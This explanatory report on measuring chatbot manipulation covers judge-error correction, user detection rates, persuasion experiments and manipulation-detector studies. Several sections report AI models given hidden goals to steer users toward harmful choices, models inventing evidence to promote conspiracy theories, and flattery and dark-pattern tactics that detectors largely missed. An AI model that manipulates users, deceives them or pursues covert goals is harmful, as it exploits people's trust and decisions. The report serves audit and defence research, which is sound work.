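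For models released in 2026, the most detailed results come from Huang and colleagues. They searched WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that had led to violations of their list, then had language models write realistic variations. This produced 969 messages and 3,147 checks, each testing one message for one behaviour. They added four models from September 2026 to the 22 they had already tested. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main judge, and two models from other companies scored the same replies.

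| Model | Checks failed, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 26.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.1% | 44.9% | 30.1% |

Progress has sometimes been fast. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, the most of any model, and 19 months later Grok-4.7 failed the fewest. Companies could have trained their models on the messages, which became public in May 2026, but Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on longer conversations that the researchers kept private.

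Again, these rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that older models had failed on. They also aren't propensities in the sense used here. Most messages come with several checks, so the share of replies with at least one violation is higher, at 32.2% for Grok-4.7 and 40.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

A model's overall rate can improve even as one tactic becomes more common. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better overall than Claude Opus 4.7, but when users seemed to treat it as a person, its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher.

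### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose an LLM judge checks 10,000 of the budgeting chatbot's replies for false promises, and 2% of them (200) contain one. The judge has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 160 of those 200. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 clean replies, or 490. That makes 650 flags, about three quarters of them false. The judge has flagged 6.5% of all replies, more than three times the true rate of false promises.

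This is hard to see from the judge's accuracy. It labels 94.7% of the replies correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would label about 98% correctly. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two labellers agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This judge scores about 0.36, and the one that never flags anything scores 0.

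An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can work back to the true rate. Let *p* be the true rate, *q* the share of replies the judge flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flags consist of correct ones and false ones:

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.015 / 0.75, which is 2%. Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It corrects the total but doesn't identify which flags are false, so someone still has to read the flagged replies before accusing a company.

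When a tactic is rare, a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the specificity were 94%, the same 6.5% would imply a true rate of 0.7%, and if it were 96%, the true rate would be 3.3%. To measure specificity to within about one percentage point, people would need to label roughly 1,800 clean replies. Huang and colleagues had people label 20 replies for each behaviour in their most detailed check, which is enough to identify a bad judge but far too few to correct a low rate.

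Longer lists make false flags more common. If a judge checks for eight tactics with 95% specificity for each, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one tactic in about a third of replies that contain none. An auditor who reports propensity should therefore measure the judge's errors on the combined question of whether a reply contains any listed tactic.

In DarkBench, correcting for judge error removes most of the gap between the rates of sneaking measured by the GPT-4o and Claude judges. Three people labelled 1,680 of the benchmark's replies. Their kappa with each judge was 0.70 to 0.75 overall, but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking. The published agreement figures imply that the GPT-4o judge caught about 95% of the sneaking that people saw, but also flagged about half of the replies that people considered clean. The Claude judge caught 76% and wrongly flagged about 20%. Putting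 these figures into the formula lowers the rate measured by the GPT-4o judge from 79% to roughly 60%, and raises the Claude judge's from 49% to just over 50%. These results are rough because the published figures are rounded.

A judge's error rates in one audit may not apply to the next, because a judge can be stricter with one model's style than with another's, or more lenient towards models from its own company. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other judges did. Huang and colleagues estimated that their Claude judge might favour Claude Opus models by about 4 percentage points relative to GPT-5.4. The ranking of models hardly changed with the judge, so a benchmark may be good enough for choosing between chatbots even if its absolute rates are unreliable. A legal limit on how often a chatbot may use a tactic would need much better measurement.

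### How often users notice

Users miss a lot of manipulation when asked to report it. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, showing them eleven pairs of chatbot replies and asking whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Each pair had one manipulative reply and one neutral one. Thirty-one participants noticed unrequested product recommendations, and 31 noticed sexual role-play with a 14-year-old, but only 19 noticed a needlessly long answer and 17 noticed excessive flattery.

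Participants tended to notice replies that broke a clear social rule, pushed an agenda or wasted their time, but they often missed tactics that looked like ordinary politeness. In one scenario, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and the chatbot praised their courage, which one participant found "heart-warming". Participants who rated their own understanding of AI more highly weren't clearly better at spotting the patterns.

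This test was easy because the interviewer asked directly and there was a neutral reply for comparison. People notice much less during a real conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use ten dark patterns. Participants could flag any message, but 80% didn't flag any of the dark patterns. Even in the groups that had read definitions of the patterns beforehand, the typical participant flagged none. Participants flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences and 4% of the sycophantic ones.

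Participants followed 53.7% of the chatbot's steered suggestions when an on-screen watchdog warned them about a dark pattern as it appeared, compared with 71.7% without warnings. Yet the warned participants didn't flag significantly more messages. Every group talked to the manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many suggestions people would have followed without the dark patterns.

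A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot doesn't use manipulative tactics. For the same reason, lists based on incident reports probably underrepresent flattery and other tactics that people enjoy or take for good manners.

### What a check of individual replies can miss

Some categories are hard to define even for trained labellers. DarkBench counts attempts to foster a sense of friendship as a dark pattern, but a lonely user who asks for a few kind words may need them. Similarly, whether "you're right to cancel" is sycophantic depends on whether the user is right. In Huang and colleagues' study, two people agreed 90% of the time on whether a reply contained undue flattery, but the LLM judges agreed with them only 65% to 70% of the time. On deference, people agreed with each other only 80% of the time.

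Small changes in wording can also change the verdict. When Huang and colleagues rephrased 18 messages without changing their meaning, the judge's verdict on the reply changed in 21.9% of comparisons, and in 38.9% for hooks that prolong a conversation. An auditor should therefore try several wordings of a request, because one reply to one wording is a poor guide to how a chatbot treats that kind of request.

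*Asking Forever* (2026), a study of chatbots that drag out conversations, points out that most benchmarks also stop after one reply. Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply had used none of the listed techniques. Failure rates rose, partly because each check covered several replies, and some models did much worse than their opening replies suggested. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to 14th, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in these conversations. The test was artificial in one respect, because the users had written their later messages in response to ChatGPT rather than the tested model.

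A simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer, can react to the chatbot's replies. *Asking Forever* uses one but acknowledges that real users would be better. A simulated customer of the budgeting chatbot has no overdraft and no family to feel guilty about, so it may accept the first suggestion or politely decline. The auditor would then never see what the chatbot does when a frightened person hesitates.

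Influence by omission is harder still to find in a transcript. One scripted tactic in the *AI Watchdog* experiment was to describe one hotel in two or three warm sentences and a cheaper, higher-rated one in a single plain sentence. A judge can spot that imbalance if its instructions mention it. If the chatbot had left out the cheaper hotel altogether, the auditor would have needed a separate list of hotels to notice. Liu and colleagues included a category for chatbots that exploit a user's lack of knowledge to recommend something that benefits somebody else. To apply it reliably, a judge has to know what a good recommendation would have been.

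Other patterns appear only across many conversations. The chatbot can reasonably recommend the paid plan to someone who pays overdraft fees every month. But if it recommends the plan to 900 of 1,000 users, including most of those who have never been overdrawn, something is wrong, even if every reply is accurate and polite. An auditor could find this by counting recommendations, or by sending pairs of requests that differ only in which product the chatbot's owner sells. Neither method requires data on users' later behaviour, but the auditor has to suspect a particular bias before knowing what to count.

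## Measuring influence in single-session experiments

An experiment can reveal a chatbot's influence even if the auditor doesn't know which tactic causes it. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, explains that automated checks can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but how well an argument works depends on the reader, their prior beliefs and the context. The institute therefore relies on randomised experiments, which it has run with almost 100,000 people. The simplest kind takes a single session.

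### The standard design

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the budgeting chatbot changes what people think of the paid plan. The auditor recruits 2,000 people and asks each to rate, from 0 to 100, how worthwhile the plan is. Software then randomly assigns half to discuss their spending with the chatbot and the other half to a control group. Everyone rates the plan again afterwards. Finally, the auditor debriefs the participants by explaining the purpose of the experiment and correcting anything false the chatbot told them.

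Without random assignment, the people who talked to the chatbot might already have been keener on the plan. The control group is there because ratings can change without any persuasion, for example because people have had longer to think. Say both groups start with an average rating of 40, and the chatbot group ends at 52 and the control group at 43. The average effect is the difference between the group means:

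average effect = mean in the chatbot group − mean in the control group = 52 − 43 = 9 points

The 12-point rise in the chatbot group would overstate the chatbot's influence. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the first rating isn't strictly necessary, but adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise.

The control group can do nothing, or it can chat with an AI about an unrelated topic, which researchers call an active control. An active control accounts for effects of chatting itself, such as boredom or a better mood. Researchers can also use other comparisons, and their choice can determine whether an effect looks harmful.

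Ratings are self-reported, so many experiments also measure behaviour that involves money or a real commitment. For example, the auditor could give each participant a $10 bonus and offer a month of the paid plan for $6 of it.

An average also doesn't show how much the effect varies between people. An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine points, or that 15% of people moved by 60 points and the rest didn't move.

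### How many participants an experiment needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they assume. The approximate number of people needed is:

*n* per group = 15.7 × variance ÷ effect²

The number of people needed in each group is 15.7 times the variance of the ratings (their standard deviation squared), divided by the square of the effect to be detected. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. If ratings have a standard deviation of 22 points, detecting a 2-point effect takes 15.7 × 484 ÷ 4, or about 1,900 people per group. Detecting a 1-point effect takes four times as many, while a 10-point effect takes about 76 per group.

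Adjusting for each person's first rating can considerably reduce the number of participants needed. If people's ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance in the later ratings, and a study with about 680 people per group can detect a 2-point effect.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as subscribing, the variance in each group is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. Detecting a rise in subscriptions from 10% to 18% would take about 290 people per group, but detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take nearly 15,000.

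Small experiments can miss real effects. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people using a chatbot that listed sponsored titles first, without promoting them, chose those titles 4.4 percentage points more often than people using the search engine. The difference was not statistically significant, but reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,500 people in each group, and the whole experiment had 2,012. The result is compatible with no difference and also with a commercially valuable one.

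### Testing dark patterns with an invented subscription

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, showed how to test an interface's effects on users. They recruited 1,963 American adults for what appeared to be a survey about privacy. Near the end, participants read that the researchers had worked out their addresses and signed them up for an identity theft protection plan, which would be free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The plan didn't exist, but participants had reason to think their own money was at stake.

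The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild group saw "Accept and continue (recommended)", already selected, next to "Other options". To decline, they had to choose "Other options", say that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive group also had to get through three screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and answer a confusing question in which "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan.

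In the control group, 11.3% accepted, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group. Tripling the price made no significant difference. The 41.9% figure is probably a little high, because 65 people quit the aggressive version partway through, compared with nine in the mild group, and those who quit may have been the most determined to refuse. Counting them as refusals lowers the rate to 37%.

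People who resisted the aggressive version were noticeably annoyed. The mild version more than doubled acceptance and left people in no worse a mood than the control group, although they were somewhat less interested in taking part in another study. A company that tracked only customer anger would have little reason to drop the mild version.

The first screen produced about three quarters of the mild group's acceptances, but it wasn't necessarily the strongest tactic, because later screens reached only people who had already resisted it. Comparing tactics requires assigning each one separately. In a presentation, Strahilevitz (2022) described a second experiment that did this with 3,777 people, who each saw zero to three dark patterns.

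Half of the participants in the second experiment also had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them said yes, which meant accepting it, but only half of those people realised they had accepted. The interface changed what people did without persuading them of anything, so a belief rating would have missed the effect. Dark patterns also had a larger effect on people with less education. They raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no more than a high school diploma, and from 17.8% to 22% among people with a bachelor's degree or more.

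Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed turning this kind of test into law. A dark pattern would automatically be unlawful if it more than doubled acceptance compared with a neutral design. They acknowledged that the rule would miss some bad practices, and wanted courts to weigh those case by case. The budgeting chatbot, which raised subscriptions from 10% to 18%, would not be automatically banned. Neither would any tactic used to sell something that more than half of customers would buy anyway, since acceptance can't exceed 100%. The rule also needs some way to identify a dark pattern first, because a clear and honest explanation of a good product might double sales too.

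### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of persuasion in conversation. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The researchers instructed the AI models to provide a lot of information, the strategy that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found most persuasive of the several it tested.

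All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Their average effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
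| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results significantly. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, it lost its whole lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how far people's views moved.

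Making many factual claims isn't on Google DeepMind's list of eight manipulative cues, and it may be legitimate. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, so an auditor who asked users whether the chatbot had been honest would have learned very little about the accuracy of its claims.

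The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to an AI, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, or, in the control group, to an AI about an unrelated subject. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, making the AI more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is estimated more precisely, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

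### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how confident they were that it was true. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

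| Model and instructions | Change in belief after promotion | Change in belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard safeguards, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard safeguards, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The standard safeguards made little difference, but the instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. Promotion weakened partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the promotion conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

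This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared two separately recruited samples, with average ages of 59 and 48, instead of randomly assigning the accuracy instruction within one experiment. They also hadn't preregistered the third experiment, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to its analysis in advance. Differences between the samples could explain some of the drop, although they would probably have changed debunking as well.

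None of the four experiments had a control group that heard no persuasion. Costello and colleagues omitted one because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who chatted about something unrelated. The figures in the table are changes from before to after, so the conclusion that promotion and debunking are about equally strong depends on the assumption that beliefs would have barely changed without persuasion. If beliefs in the first experiment would have risen by 2 points anyway, promotion's true effect would be 11.6 points and debunking's 14.1, but the gap between the two groups would still be 25.7 points.

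The averages also don't show that large shifts were more common with debunking in the first experiment, where 16% of the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of the promotion group. Promotion slightly increased belief in more people, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon the theory.

A technique audit that looked only for false statements would miss some of this influence. In the second experiment, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of promotion conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can mislead with true facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. Participants didn't seem to mind. In the first two experiments, they rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's.

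The fourth experiment tested newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

Everyone who had talked to a promoting AI then learned that it might have misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, this debrief lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The correction came immediately, so the result doesn't show how easily a correction could undo the same belief a month later.

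### Whether the results apply to ordinary users

Participants in these experiments are paid volunteers, and people who would never agree to debate a stranger online may respond differently. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the AI had a significant advantage over humans in 45 of 49 subgroups, which suggests that the advantage holds across differences in age and politics, but the data don't cover people who don't join surveys. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone whose belief was outside the range of 25 to 75, so their results don't apply to firm believers or sceptics. In their sample, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. An audit of a chatbot with many regular users should therefore recruit frequent AI users.

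A bigger problem for auditors is that the researchers told the AI models to persuade and, in most of the conspiracy experiments, allowed the models to lie. The results therefore show what the models can do on request. To learn how a company's budgeting chatbot affects customers, an auditor has to test it with the company's own instructions and let participants ask it about budgeting.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer to please them. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis didn't change the results. An active control only partly solves the problem, because people who chatted about a neutral topic have no reason to think the researchers want them to change their opinion on tax policy. Comparing AI with human persuaders is safer, since both groups faced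 an attempt to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that a small part of the AI's effect remained months later, which is hard to explain by a wish to please the researchers.

Behavioural outcomes help with this problem, and they sometimes differ from ratings. Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion increased it by at most 8.8 points, which wasn't statistically significant, even though promotion and debunking had changed private beliefs by similar amounts. The researchers take this as evidence that participants weren't just trying to please them. However, the posts were hypothetical, and participants may have been willing to move a slider to please a researcher but not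 to embarrass themselves in front of their friends.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the debating study, used petitions as well as ratings. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information did less to get people to act. An auditor concerned about subscriptions should therefore measure subscriptions. The stakes also matter, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving away part of one's wages, and accepting a free trial isn't the same as paying for a subscription. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, 73.7% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the first month, though Strahilevitz suspects that far fewer would have cancelled.

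Finally, participants have a conversation that they might not have outside the experiment. Few people would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a campaign's chatbot unless someone paid them. If 5% of the people a campaign contacted had that conversation, and each moved by 13 points, the average shift across everyone contacted would be 0.65 points. An experiment can also underestimate influence, because someone who comes to the budgeting chatbot with a real overdraft may be easier to influence than a paid volunteer.

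Even for ordinary interfaces, evidence from real use is still patchy, and Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) call it "diffuse" in *A Systematic Review of User Experiments on the Effects of Dark Patterns*. The obvious remedy is to run randomised experiments on real customers, who have their own money at stake and their own reasons for using the product. Luguri and Strahilevitz pointed out that Amazon or Microsoft could do this easily, and suspected that companies had already run such tests and kept the results secret. They had no customers of their own, so they had to invent a plan to sell.

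## Studies that record techniques and effects in the same conversations

An auditor who has only transcripts needs to know whether conversations with more of the listed techniques change users more. Testing this requires counting techniques and measuring effects in the same conversations, which few research teams have done. Those that have mostly found that technique counts predict influence poorly. But some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, and experiments on companion apps show that a well-timed tactic can have a large effect on what people do next.

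### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The largest test is the Google DeepMind study that uses the list of eight manipulative cues. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investing and health supplements in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale or, for investing, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly gave each person a set of flip cards arguing for one side, a chatbot instructed to persuade them to take one side, or a chatbot instructed to do so with manipulative cues. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements.

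In conversations about public policy, an LLM judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the chatbot told only to persuade. If these cues influence people, the first chatbot should have changed noticeably more people's minds.

| Share of participants who... | Flip cards | Chatbot told to persuade | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
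| **Policy:** strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Investing:** strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
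| switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two chatbots. People who started neutral or on the chatbot's side counted as strengthened if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. People who started on the other side counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint.

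In conversations about policy, one chatbot used a cue in more than three times as many replies as the other, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally helpful, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5. This is the study's clearest evidence that an auditor can't infer how much a chatbot influences users from how often it uses these cues.

The cues may still have had an effect. The chatbot told to manipulate did at least slightly better on all twelve outcomes, though by only a tenth of a percentage point for donations. The same people contribute to several outcomes, so the results aren't independent, but they fit a small real effect that the individual tests couldn't detect. For switching sides on policy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +10 percentage points.

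All three significant differences are in investing and health. Neither domain has cue counts, because the researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations. The health result is also hard to interpret. The chatbot told only to persuade did worse there than the flip cards, which were unusually persuasive in that domain, and participants found the chatbot repetitive and not very helpful. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. An instruction to manipulate could have made the chatbot more persuasive just by making it livelier.

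When language models stood in for the participants, the share of policy replies with a cue roughly doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%, so an audit using simulated users would have overstated how often real people encounter these cues. Beliefs and behaviour also didn't always change together. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than the others to sign up or pay for something, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views.

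### Why guilt can look as if it backfires

The DeepMind researchers also checked whether participants who encountered a particular cue were more likely to change their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while othering and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. No cue correlated significantly with behaviour.

The researchers didn't randomly assign the individual cues, so they can't conclude that guilt puts people off. A chatbot may try guilt mainly on users who are already resisting.

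Suppose the budgeting chatbot talks to 500 hesitant users and 500 keen ones. Without guilt, 5% of the hesitant users and 30% of the keen ones would subscribe, and guilt adds 5 percentage points in both groups. The chatbot uses guilt on 300 of the hesitant users and 100 of the keen ones. Of these 400 users, 65 (16%) subscribe. Of the other 600, 130 (22%) subscribe. Guilt appears to reduce subscriptions, even though it raised the chance of subscribing for every user it was used on.

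The bias can also make a technique look more effective than it is. A chatbot might malign politicians mostly when a user has already complained about them, so the maligning could appear to cause a change of mind that would have happened anyway. The researchers did randomise the comparison between the two chatbots, so it avoids this problem and is better evidence than the correlations for single cues.

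Rare cues are also hard to assess, because even a large effect can produce a weak correlation. If a cue appears in 5% of conversations and raises the chance of switching sides from 50% to 65%, its correlation with switching is only about 0.07. If it appeared in half of all conversations, the same effect would produce a correlation of 0.15. An auditor therefore shouldn't take a cue off the list just because its correlation is weak, since the cue may be rare.

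The researchers also tested individual cues for significance without correcting for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes would give 32 correlations, of which one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researchers left out cues with too few cases, so they probably ran fewer tests than that, but the signs of the correlations for particular cues should still be replicated before anyone uses them to build a weighted list.

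### Hidden goals with and without a script

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomised the tactics more directly. Its 233 participants imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed their scenario with one of three versions of GPT-4o: a neutral assistant, an agent with the hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option, or an agent with the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

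| Share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, but the figures above match its reported effect sizes. With either set of figures, the hidden goal did a lot of harm, and adding the list of strategies did not increase it.

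Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that tactics don't matter. The agent without the list was still instructed to reason about the user's emotions and the weaknesses of their personality type, and then to pick a strategy. It could have come up with the same tactics, and the published tactic counts can't show whether it did because they cover only the agent with the list. The groups were also small, at about 38 people making three decisions each, so the data can't rule out a difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Judged by participants' ratings of the options, the agent with the list was more effective for purchases and less effective for emotional problems.

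The agent with the list mostly chose pleasant strategies. It used what the researchers call pleasure induction in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about purchases. Guilt and urgency, which match two of DeepMind's cues, together accounted for only about 5% of replies in both settings. An auditor using the eight cues would probably have missed most of what this agent was doing, even though its instructions spelled out the manipulation.

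The list may have made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of participants who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only a hidden goal. The difference is about six people, so the evidence is weak, but scripted tactics would plausibly be more conspicuous than improvised ones.

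### Detectors compared with belief change

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested existing manipulation detectors against changes in people's beliefs. In the PUPPET study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden goal, which could be beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on AI. Before each reply, it received three randomly drawn tactics, such as flattery or scarcity, and could use one or none. In the other two conditions, it gave balanced advice.

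Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction. The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion.

This produced nine scores. Eight of them had no statistically significant correlation with the size of the belief shift (−0.05 to 0.04). The best predictor was the ninth, a rating from 1 to 5 of how persuasive the conversation was overall. Its correlation was 0.137, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief shift.

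Several of the detectors came from settings quite unlike everyday advice, including film dialogue and courtroom transcripts, so a list written for everyday advice might do better. Even trained people found the tactics hard to label, and two annotators agreed on which tactic a reply used, if any, in only 55% of cases.

The outcome was also an odd one for a manipulation detector to predict, because 30 points of movement counted the same whether it came from harmful steering or from balanced advice that cleared up a misunderstanding. Even a perfect detector of manipulation would score close to zero if honest advice moved people about as far as manipulation did. A harmful hidden goal roughly doubled the odds that a participant shifted towards the harmful belief, which shows more clearly what the detectors missed.

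Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating, and the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The persuasiveness rating's correlation with the same changes was 0.095. The earlier figure of 0.137 isn't directly comparable because it covers only the size of the change, while the models also predicted its direction.

More importantly, the models' input included each person's starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer twice. If the ratings before and after have the same spread and correlate at 0.7, predictions based only on the starting rating would correlate with the change at 0.39. Much of the models' accuracy could therefore have come from the starting rating rather than the conversation.

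Adding people's age, personality and values made little consistent difference. The models did best when the chatbot had a harmful goal and information about the user, perhaps because the steering was more obvious. GPT-4o reached 0.54 in those conversations. Overall, its typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone.

### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

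Noise in either measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between conversations or people, so a score with no noise has a reliability of 1. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of technique score × reliability of effect measure)

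If reliability is 0.6 for the technique score and 0.5 for the measure of belief change, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.25 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.14. PUPPET found almost exactly this correlation for overall persuasiveness.

A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for a change score, even one from a simple slider, because the score contains the noise from two ratings. If each rating has a reliability of 0.85 and the two correlate at 0.7, subtraction cancels much of what they share, and the change has a reliability of 0.5.

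These reliabilities are illustrative, and PUPPET's real ones could be higher or lower. With the same values, the correction would raise a correlation of 0.04 to only 0.07, so noise is a poor explanation for the eight detectors' near-zero correlations.

The correction also gives little help to an auditor who has to choose which conversations to examine. If the auditor has time to read 100 out of 1,000 and wants the 100 in which users' beliefs moved most, choosing at random would find about 10 of them. If both scores follow a bell curve, choosing by a score that correlates with belief change at 0.137 would find about 15, and choosing by one that correlates at 0.46 would still find only about 30. The second score also depends on a starting rating that ordinary transcripts don't contain.

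### Counting facts

Noise matters less to an auditor who compares whole systems, because much of it averages out over thousands of conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a correlation of this kind, and it is much higher. The experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, and the researchers told the AI models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random.

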